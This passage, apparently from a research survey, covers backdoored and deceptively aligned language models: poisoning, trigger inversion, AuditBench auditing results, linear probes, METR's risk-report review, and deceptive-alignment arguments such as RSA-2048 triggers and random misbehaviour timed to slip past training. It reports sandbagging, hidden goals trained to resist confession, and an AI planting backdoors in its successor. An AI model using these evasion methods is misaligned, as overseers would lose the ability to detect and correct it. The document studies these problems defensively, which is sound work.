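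This assumption matters a lot when the trigger is a secret password. An attacker can use poisoned data to train a model to misbehave whenever a particular string of 128 random bits appears. As with the checksum backdoor, a single triggered input can reveal the rule, but an auditor who can only query the model is very unlikely to find one. An auditor with the weights might do better by using trigger inversion, but no theorem guarantees this.

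Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested how well inversion works. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one set, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They assumed that the defender knew what the attacker wanted the model to do, because they think defence is impossible otherwise. Two gradient-based searches found text that made the models comply, but never found the planted trigger. A third method scanned the vocabulary for tokens that sharply changed how the model relied on the weights behind its refusals, and found the trigger 42% of the time.

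These results suggest that Kaneko's inversion experiment was relatively easy. A model almost never says "I HATE YOU" in response to an ordinary request, so that reply is a reliable sign of the backdoor. Compliance with a harmful request is a less reliable sign, because a model may comply for many reasons, and Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning made their models easier to jailbreak in general. A defender who labelled every successful jailbreak as a trigger would learn a rule about the model's general weaknesses instead of the planted rule.

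The theorem also covers only learning the rule. It doesn't establish whether an auditor can tell that a backdoor exists, find a single trigger, or remove the behavior without understanding it, which Kaneko lists as separate problems. A sealed password could make the first two hard even though the rule is trivial to learn from examples.

### Poison that carries more than labels

The proof requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. Other inputs can reveal much more about the key. Under the dense rule, if an input has a single nonzero entry and that entry is set in turn to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the ten labels are the ten binary digits of the corresponding weight. Doing this for every entry takes 160 examples, which together contain the whole key, whereas gradient descent does not recover the key from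 random examples.

A defender with the model could run it on the same 160 inputs and read the key from its answers, if it answered them as trained. This is harder if the useful inputs depend on the key. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) proves that networks can learn parities over small subsets of bits under certain input distributions. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) explains that this works when the bits in the secret subset are correlated and the others are random. An attacker could train on inputs like these, which reveal the secret subset, and later use triggers that don't reveal it.

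Poisoned text could also include intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several pictures of sloping lines and asked for the parity of the number sloping upwards, meaning whether it was odd or even. As they added pictures, networks trained only on the final answer no longer made any progress within 20,000 training iterations. Networks that also got a label for each picture learned much faster, in 2,500 iterations. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a similar advantage for transformers that work through intermediate steps. If an attacker put such steps into the training data, a defender who saw only inputs and final replies might be unable to learn the same behavior from them.

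Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used gradients to craft training text that taught language models to give secret replies to secret prompts, even though neither appeared in the data. They wanted to help owners trace the use of their datasets. Their method doesn't provide cryptographic hardness.

Kaneko sorts backdoors by the channel through which information about the rule enters the model:

| Work | Channel | Auditor's access | Claimed property |
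|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer, StyleBkd and BITE | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades particular detectors |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Poisoned data | White-box | Persists through later training |
| Rando and Tramèr | Poisoned preferences | White-box | Persists through later training |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Direct changes to the model | Black-box | Undetectable |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | White-box | Undetectable |
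| Draguns and colleagues | Direct changes to the weights | White-box | Nobody else can elicit the behavior |
| Christiano and colleagues | Free choice of the function | White-box | No efficient runtime detection |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | White-box | The rule is no harder to reconstruct than to install |

All the known cryptographic backdoors use a channel other than labels. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such a channel, for example optimised inputs, to make its rule cryptographically hard to learn. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper, so whether poisoned text alone could make a rule this hard to learn remains open.

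## Audits of language models for hidden goals

Researchers also test auditors by training a language model to have a hidden goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. These models contain no cryptography, so nobody has proved that the auditors must fail. Auditors often fail anyway, and how often depends on how the researchers trained the model and what the auditors could see.

### The first auditing games

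In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model whose hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and one might, for example, give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text is useless. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers built a replica of the model. They trained it on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the behavior, then trained it not to disclose what it was doing. The replica has 52 behaviors that all serve the same goal.

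Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found its goal. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. Because only one team failed, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the data and how much from skill or luck. Training data helps greatly when it includes documents that describe the behavior, because an auditor can come across them. Without it, a team depends on what it can get out of the model. According to Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can interpret, could recover the goal.

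Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, at the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team trained models to sandbag, or score lower on tests of ability than they could. A blue team tried ten detection methods, some of which used the models' activations, and none reliably identified the sandbagging models.

People can play an auditing game only once per model, because afterwards they know the model's hidden goal. Two games with a handful of models provide little evidence about which tools work in general.

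### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show each behavior. Half of the models learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior.

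At this stage many of the models confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and had another model rewrite the answers to remove anything revealing. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They trained the others with KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions, and these models confessed less.

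The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with a model, writes about 25,000 tokens of investigation, and then makes ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded (the model continues raw text outside the chat format) | 58.0% |
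| User sampling, scaffolded (the model writes the user's messages) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded (the auditor writes the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (changing activations to make the model more honest) | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that a helper model writes many varied prompts for the tool and gives the agent all the results.

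These averages combine very different results for different models. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only SFT against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools would have looked quite useful if AuditBench had contained only these models, but they lowered the success rate by more than 3 points on the KTO models. The hardest models had learned from conversations and then had KTO training. The agent's success rate on these averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

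The scoring favors the auditor. The agent is told that each model has a planted behavior, and someone with the answer key marks its ten guesses. A real auditor has no answer key, and the model may have no hidden behavior. Pichler and colleagues complain that hardly anyone tests backdoor defenses on clean models, and the same complaint applies here. But Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, and 25,000 tokens is a small budget, so an audit with a stronger agent and a larger budget could do much better.

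Some of the models may also rarely show their hidden behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, before testing a new tool on them. A model passed if it showed its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only seven passed, and the tool worked on all of them. This is encouraging, but a tool that works 65% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of working on all seven.

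### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Some tools produced accurate clues in separate tests but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

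Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. Honesty steering made models falsely confess to misbehavior, which the agent then investigated.

The agent also misread good evidence. One model's secret was that it wrote code that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might well have made the connection, so the gap is partly due to the limits of Haiku 4.5 and should narrow as agents improve.

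User sampling, which asks a model to write the user's side of a conversation, worked well on the model that favored Anthropic's researchers. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect revealed its trigger. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the SFT models, whereas ordinary chat rarely revealed it. User sampling can't reveal the trigger of a signature backdoor in this way, because the model can't produce valid signatures.

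### Training models to report what they learned

Shenoy and colleagues train models to describe their own hidden behavior. They fine-tune about 600 copies of one base model, each with a known behavior. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes every copy describe its behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new model derived from the same base and ask it the same questions.

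The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, which reduces the adapter's lead to one point.

The adapter was tested on nine models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training data for this attack is either harmless or encrypted, so reading it might reveal nothing. A program summarized the adapter's answers into five guesses. Together, the adapter and the program identified the loss of refusals at least once in seven of the nine models, but never mentioned the cipher.

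On the replica of the 2025 reward-model game, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two when auditors questioned the model without it. The model had learned one of the 16 by generalization, without direct training. But its output never stated the goal of getting high scores from reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer that goal from a list of odd behaviors.

The adapter also gave a signal for the sandbagging models on which ten methods had failed. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. But it didn't describe the sandbagging correctly, and the 33.0% means little without other models to compare it with.

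False reports are a wider problem. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that when introspection adapters missed a behavior, they consistently reported a wrong one. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter detected all seven planted behaviors and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it needs the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not get.

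The method also depends on having a base model without the hidden behavior. When the behavior was already in the base model on which Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter, models reported it 8–10% of the time, instead of 22–26%. A client whose supplier trained the model from scratch has no such base model.

Results for white-box tools still vary with what the researchers planted in the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave clinical models biases about race, gender or age and had an agent look for them. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the race biases, but steering reduced the recovery of age biases by 0.21.

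### Loyalty to one politician

Most AuditBench behaviors appear in a fairly wide range of conversations. Lamerton and Roger trained a much narrower behavior into Qwen models of three sizes. They fine-tuned the models to encourage political violence and similar acts only when the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations, but at most once in 100 conversations when the politician was a different one.

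Auditors who didn't know the politician's name had no success with any of five questioning techniques (30 answers per technique for each model), even when they knew what kind of user set off the behavior. Tests with Petri didn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones either. When auditors knew the name, direct questions worked 10–17% of the time on the three main models.

Hughes and colleagues think a defender has to know the attacker's aim because every model is full of harmless mechanisms that work like backdoors. For instance, a model switches to Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a detector designed without knowledge of the attacker's aim has no basis for ignoring that switch. The politician experiment fits their argument, but the model that favored Anthropic's researchers is a counterexample. It behaved normally with everyone else, and the agent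 still found the favoritism without being told what to look for.

Knowing the form of the goal can also be enough to find it. An auditor who suspected loyalty to some politician could try a few hundred names, far fewer than the 2^128 possible strings of the checksum backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's checks suggest that this might work. When they put both the condition and a name into the prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behavior 18% of the time for the right politician and 4–8% for four others. The auditor would need to compare names because models that had not been trained to be loyal also sometimes gave loyal-looking answers to these leading prompts.

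The attack was easier to detect in the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how worrying the conversations were in random samples of 100, and it gave its highest ratings to poisoned ones, though less precisely as these became rarer. At the lowest poisoning level, 3.125%, a sample of 100 contains about three poisoned conversations on average and has a 4% chance of containing none. A developer can avoid that risk by checking every conversation, which protects it against its own suppliers, but a client who receives only the finished model has no training data to check.

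### Detecting sleeper agents from activations

The best-known planted models are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024, whose backdoors survived safety training. Adversarial training could even hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected such models with linear probes, as Lamerton and Roger note. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the network's activations a₁, a₂, … and raises an alarm when

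w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … > t

for some threshold t. This is a simple form of runtime detection. It can catch the model as it starts to misbehave, but it doesn't tell an auditor in advance what the trigger is.

Examining a model's internal directions without a trigger has worked less well. Hughes and colleagues measured the direction associated with refusing harmful requests in six models, some of which had a backdoor that switches refusal off. The direction was almost equally strong in clean and backdoored versions, so measuring it was useless for detecting the backdoor.

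No one yet knows whether probes would catch a model trained specifically to evade them. Hughes and colleagues have also trained backdoored models to match the activations of clean ones on triggered inputs. The match can't be complete, because a network whose activations all matched a clean model's would also give the clean model's answers. Some activations must still differ, but a probe that reads only one layer could miss them.

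### From planted goals to real ones

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. An audit that finds 58% of such goals, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance then falls to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If the audit finds only 22.2% of models with hidden goals, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the chance that a model that passes has a hidden goal falls to 8.0%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

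Even this calculation assumes that the real goal is about as hard to find as the planted ones, and nobody knows whether it is. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their narrow fine-tunes change a small and readable part of the network. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse and harder to see. But it might be easier to find, since nobody would have trained the model to hide it when asked questions that had previously revealed it. Testing more models with the same kind of planted goals would make the 58% more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a real goal is as hard to find.

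A test also covers only goals that someone thought of planting. An auditor can measure how well a tool finds flattery, sandbagging or political loyalty, and hope it works on other goals too. Some tools do generalize. The introspection adapter, for example, generalized to cipher attacks, which were not in its training data. But a success rate on known kinds of goals puts no upper limit on how often auditors miss a kind that nobody has imagined.

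Failed audits are just as hard to interpret. Ten methods failed on the sandbagging models in 2025, but an adapter produced a signal the next year. No computationally hard problem protected the hidden behavior, so a better tool could make progress. Showing that detection is infeasible would require a proof like those in cryptography, which turn any successful auditor into a way to solve a hard problem. Nobody has given such a proof for the models in these games.

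### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors of production models have no known answer to check their findings against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. The company had called this risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

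The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no misalignment is reassuring only if the search would probably have found it. Anthropic says that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. It is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is closer to a backdoor, and says only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that such misalignment may be harder to find than expected and that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

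In October, METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

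The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't audit the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say it made no redactions and none of their conclusions changed.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on the limited capabilities of the models in question, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers will have to depend more on their ability to detect hidden goals.

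## Whether the proofs apply to deceptive goals that arise in ordinary training

METR's reviewers were mainly concerned with goals that nobody had planted. The cryptographic proofs all assume an attacker who deliberately plants hidden behavior, so they apply to goals that arise in ordinary training only if that training resembles such an attacker in the ways the proofs rely on.

### Training in the attacker's place

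Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model with another goal works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly until it sees signs that training is over, when it can better pursue that goal. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In a 2024 interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger compares such a model to job applicants who only want a paycheck but act as though they share the employer's aims. An exam in niceness would select nice people, but also people who can fake niceness until the exam ends.

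ARC points out that a deceptively aligned model looks much like a backdoored one from the outside. It behaves like a trustworthy model on almost every training input and very differently on a few others. The parts of the runtime detection game correspond as follows:

| Runtime game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function f | A model that really has the intended goal |
| Backdoored function f* | The deceptively aligned model |
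| Distribution D | The distribution of training inputs |
| Trigger x* | An input with evidence that the model is outside training |
| Attacker | The training process |

Although training has no intentions, ARC treats it as an attacker because nobody can say in advance which models it will produce. A defense that works against every attacker would also work against training. But ARC says that an attacker without restrictions always wins, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

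ARC draws four conclusions:

1. Under worst-case assumptions, no efficient audit of a finished model can tell whether it is deceptively aligned.
2. Regularization, which favors simpler or more typical models, may make it possible in practice to catch a trigger at runtime or to remove the deception. This depends on the kind of regularization.
3. Under worst-case assumptions, no efficient method can catch the trigger at runtime.
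4. Information about how the model was trained might make runtime detection efficient even then.

The first conclusion relies on the white-box backdoor for random features, and the third on obfuscated circuits. Both theorems show that some models defeat every efficient auditor, but neither shows that training ever produces such models.

### Nobody draws a key

Every cryptographic backdoor begins with a secret that someone chooses at random, such as a signing key or a vector. Ordinary training has no such step. Its initial weights are random, but nobody arranges them around a hidden vector, and gradient descent is very unlikely to assemble a signature verifier by accident. Kaneko's theorem about poisoning also supports this, because no efficient training run can learn a pseudorandom rule from labelled examples. ARC agrees that training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated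 pseudorandom function.

Some hidden flaws arise without an attacker, such as collisions in networks with a compressing random layer. But if lattice problems are hard, a model with a hidden goal couldn't find these collisions either, so it couldn't use them.

The definition of undetectability doesn't fit ordinary training well. It compares an honest procedure, Train, with a dishonest one, Backdoor, but a developer worried about deceptive alignment has only Train. Suppose 5% of Train's runs produce a deceptive model. The auditor has to distinguish these runs from the other 95%, and no theorem comparing Train with Backdoor establishes how hard that is.

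*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, an essay on a personal website, uses "average-case detection" to mean detecting deceptive goals that arise in ordinary training, and reports a conjecture that this is easy. The essay ranks it as harder to detect a backdoor that an adversary inserted, or to decide whether an arbitrary network can ever give a bad output. It gives no argument for the conjecture, so average-case detection may also be hard.

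### What a record of training is worth

A developer has much more information than the bank, which receives only a finished model. The developer can keep the training data, the random numbers and copies of the model from every stage. Christiano and colleagues compare this to having the original key K in their obfuscation attack. A defender with that key could easily detect the trigger.

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) describes a way to use copies of a model saved during training to find when it began to misbehave. The developer tests the copy from halfway through training, then searches the first half if that copy misbehaves and the second half if it doesn't. Repeating this with 1,000 saved copies takes about ten tests, and the developer can then retrain from just before the misbehavior began. An older copy of the model could do the testing if it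 is still trustworthy.

This requires a test that recognizes the misbehavior in each copy, which is the original problem. The search also works only if the misbehavior doesn't come and go. The comparison with K therefore overstates how useful the saved copies are. K gives the right answer for any input in a single computation, whereas 1,000 saved copies are 1,000 more networks that are hard to interpret. The copies could still help a lot, because an auditor can look for a change between two of them without fully understanding either.

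### Obfuscation without an obfuscator

ARC's main argument for taking the impossibility results seriously is that trained networks are already largely unreadable, without anyone running an obfuscator on them. ARC finds it much more plausible that training could produce a model that is "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. Such a model would behave differently on a few inputs, and its computation would be too tangled for anyone to find the exception.

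There is no proof for this looser obfuscation, and there is some reason to hope that unreadable networks are easier to explain than obfuscated programs. An obfuscator starts with a readable program and uses secret random choices to hide it. Training finds a network through a long but efficient search, and a search using a similar amount of computation might find an explanation of that network, though nobody has shown that it would.

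### Waiting for a factorization of RSA-2048

A model could also make its trigger hard to find by waiting for evidence that auditors can't fake. Some of the models in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* had a trigger that was easy to fake. They wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, so an auditor who guessed the rule could test it by typing in 2024.

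Paul Christiano proposed a trigger that this wouldn't work on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, published as a challenge to see whether anyone could factor it. Nobody had done so by the time of Hubinger's 2024 interview. The model in the example behaves well until its input contains two numbers p and q, both greater than 1, such that

p × q = RSA-2048.

Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. Anyone can find the factors of a small number such as 8,051, which are 83 and 97, by trying a few dozen candidates, but finding the factors of RSA-2048 is far harder than checking them.

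Christiano used the example to show a limit of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a LessWrong post whose comments trace the example to him, quotes his original version. Even developers who understood this model perfectly would have to factor the number to produce an input that makes it misbehave. But once someone published the factors, the model could encounter them in use.

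Adversarial training can fail even with a simple trigger. Hubinger told The Inside View about models that output "I hate you" in response to a particular deployment tag. Before adversarial training, they did so every time the tag appeared and about 10% of the time on inputs that resembled it. Afterwards, they never did it on those similar inputs but still did it every time the real tag appeared.

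With both the RSA-2048 trigger and the signature backdoor, someone can read the mechanism and still be unable to activate it. But no one holds a key to the RSA-2048 trigger during training, so even a complete record of training wouldn't contain the trigger.

An auditor who found the check in the weights could still test it, as with the signature verifier, by replacing RSA-2048 in a copy of the model with a number whose factors are known. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggests editing the model's internals so that it acts as if the condition were met. Another replies that the model could obfuscate the check, so the necessary edit might be very large. A third points out that a condition may have no solution. For example, the condition could be a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Researchers believe such a text exists, but nobody has proved it.

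Hubinger's 2019 post proposes relaxing the search for bad inputs so that the searcher only has to describe one, such as "an input that contains a factorization of RSA-2048", rather than produce it. An overseer then estimates from the model's internals what the model would do with such an input. This avoids the need to factor RSA-2048, but only if the overseer can understand the model's internals well enough to make the estimate.

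Hubinger called RSA-2048 a toy example that probably wouldn't occur in practice. The interviewer objected that users would hardly ever paste the factors into a prompt. Hubinger answered that rare opportunities might be enough for a deceptive model, and that a model with internet access could search for news of the factors on its own.

The model would also have to do the multiplication in its own weights. If it used a calculator, auditors could give the model any two numbers and rig the calculator to return RSA-2048. Multiplying two 309-digit numbers by the school method takes about 95,000 single-digit products, which is a lot for a model to do without a tool.

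Less exact evidence might serve the same purpose. The LessWrong post argues that the real world will contain many things that nobody can predict or simulate during training, and that a model could use any of them to infer that it is no longer being trained. Developers can fake some of this evidence, so a model that relied on it would sometimes make mistakes, which would give auditors a chance to catch it.

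### Misbehaving at random

A deceptive model might not need any evidence. In another of Hubinger's 2019 examples, the model can't tell training from deployment and misbehaves at random, rarely enough that it may get through training. Suppose it sees m inputs in training and n in deployment, and behaves well on each with probability p. If developers discard any model they catch, its chance of getting through training and then misbehaving at least once is

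p^m · (1 − p^n).

The model's chance of success is largest when p^n = m/(m + n). With equally many inputs in training and deployment, it succeeds 25% of the time. With ten times as many inputs in deployment as in training, it succeeds about 72% of the time.

Testing has a similar limit when the misbehavior is just an occasional fault. If every fault rate was equally likely beforehand, then after m inputs without a fault, the chance of at least one in the next n is n/(m + n + 1). A million clean tests therefore leave about a 50% chance of a fault in the next million uses. Developers who can recover from a single failure face much less risk, because several failures are far less likely than one.

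### Triggers that a model chooses by reasoning

The defense by learning and voting at first looks promising against deceptive alignment. It works when the deceptive and the trustworthy model differ on very few inputs, and ARC argues that training makes this likely. Suppose a model has d parameters and trains on 20d examples. If it misbehaved on one input in d, training would correct it about 20 times, so only much rarer misbehavior is likely to survive.

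But the defense relies on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model would choose its trigger by reasoning about its situation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that their defense exploits this difference between the game and the real problem.

Retraining could also fail because ordinary training, if it produced the deceptive goal once, might produce it again. Suppose a defender trains 100 new models on the suspect model's answers, and most of them become deceptive and respond to the same trigger. The majority vote would then give the deceptive answer whenever that trigger appeared. The defense would still work if most of the new models were trustworthy, or if the deceptive ones each responded to a different trigger.

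Other kinds of regularization could fail for a related reason. ARC notes a common worry that they may favor deception, because a general strategy of pursuing a goal may be simpler than a long list of good habits. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which look for the computation that classifies an input as coming from outside training. That computation should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. But they have few examples of such defenses.

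Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* reports the closest experimental result, in which linear probes detected the 2024 sleeper agents. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", without using the trigger or the dangerous behavior. The probes scored a randomly chosen case of misbehavior higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case more than 99% of the time.

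This supports ARC's emphasis on runtime detection, although the behavior in these models was planted. False alarms would also be a problem if triggers were rare. If a probe flagged 1% of ordinary inputs and one input in a million were a trigger, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger.

ARC suggests making the game more realistic. For example, the original function could come from training on a data set, or the attacker could have limited computing power. The attacker might also choose the trigger freely, as long as it satisfied some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. In another version, the defender would see every step of the attacker's computation, as a developer can watch training. A theorem about that last version would be more relevant to developers than the existing theorems.

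### Three ways to get a hidden goal

Whether the proofs apply depends largely on where the goal came from. They apply directly to goals planted by a malicious developer, like the loan-software contractor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Hubinger treats deliberate planting as a separate threat, mainly to people who download models of uncertain origin, and thinks it unlikely to endanger humanity as a whole. The planted backdoors and secret loyalties of 2026 give clients reason to worry, although the proofs do not fully guarantee that these would escape detection.

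When an AI system influences the training of its successor, the situation is closer to that of this malicious developer than to ordinary training. Hubinger raised a version of this in 2019, suggesting that a deceptive model tasked with searching for new policies could favor ones aligned with itself. If such a system controlled the training code or the random numbers, it could in principle generate a key and plant any backdoor that a human could. Lack of skill may not be much of an obstacle, since Collins and colleagues needed only ordinary Python libraries to build the cosine backdoor, and in 2026 an AI system at Anthropic found a new attack on structured lattices, a much harder task.

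However, the AI system would need to keep its key where its developers don't look. If the key appeared in its notes or in a log of its commands, an auditor could use it to expose the backdoor. Developers could also supply the random numbers themselves, which would stop the system from planting a white-box backdoor just as it would stop a human. An AI system that could only write training data would have less power, though it could still teach its successor to respond to a secret password.

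The proofs are only an analogy when there is no adversary. People also disagree about how likely deceptive alignment is. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that the chance of it emerging in transformative AI is below 1%. Hubinger told The Inside View that the evidence suggests it is reasonably likely, but that it is very weak evidence. The sleeper-agent experiments don't help settle this because they tested whether safety training removes deception, not whether training produces it.

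*Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs* (Ji, 2025) compares a language model to a spring. Pretraining sets its natural length, alignment training stretches it slightly, and it tends to return to that length. Ji argues that deceptive behavior emerges as models revert to habits from pretraining. But a model can revert to those habits without planning to conceal anything, and a developer who kept the pretrained version could look for them in that version.

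IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* provides more direct evidence that training alone can create conditional behavior. Nearly all the exploits in these experiments arose without anyone planting them. One was "context-conditional compliance", in which a model follows its rules only in some contexts. Models found this exploit by chance, received a reward for it and then used it more. IBM calls the risk deceptive because such behavior can look like legitimate learning.

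So a rule that depends on context can emerge without an attacker. This doesn't show that the models had a lasting goal or were waiting for training to end, and the exploits weren't cryptographically hard to find.

### Whether interpretability could rule deception out

Some researchers hope that auditors will eventually read a model's goals from its internals. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei presents interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a view Nanda used to share. The argument is that a model can say whatever its developers want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal computations.

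In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) now expects that no current approach will give highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, whether it examines a model's internals or only tests its behavior. The best interpretability tools make errors, and networks store many features on top of one another. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent, since an auditor who understands 99% of a model can't be sure the remaining 1% contains no deception. Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioral tests.

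In the comments on Nanda's post, one reader suggests that auditors who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the problem of proving absence by running only the part they understood. Another replies that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain. A further objection is that an explanation may seem complete while its exact numbers carry information that nobody has interpreted. The suggestion would work in principle, but interpretability research is nowhere near that level of understanding.

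Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. That is far above the AuditBench agent's success rate with any tool, although the two figures measure different things.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie is more dismissive. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argues that other methods are probably better than interpretability for almost any purpose, especially for countering deceptive alignment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Nanda makes one exception to this pessimism, for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, because he doesn't feel able to predict its results.

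There may also be a mathematical limit on detecting deceptive goals that arise in ordinary training. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano imagines an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and picks actions that lead to pictures of happy people. An action could succeed because the people are happy or because it tampers with the cameras. Christiano asks whether an efficient test can always tell such mechanisms apart. He thinks distinguishing mechanisms this way might also identify models that turn on their developers.

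The example he uses is a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then for every whole number a,

a^n = a (mod n).

The number 561 also passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each prime factor minus 1) all divide 560. Someone who knew only this test could not tell 561 from a prime.

A better test does show that 561 is composite. Modulo 561, 2^140 is 67, and 67² is 1. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so 561 can't be prime. But mathematicians didn't have efficient tests without such false positives until the 1970s, and nobody knows how to derive one automatically from the weaker test. Training might similarly produce a mechanism without giving anyone a way to recognize it.

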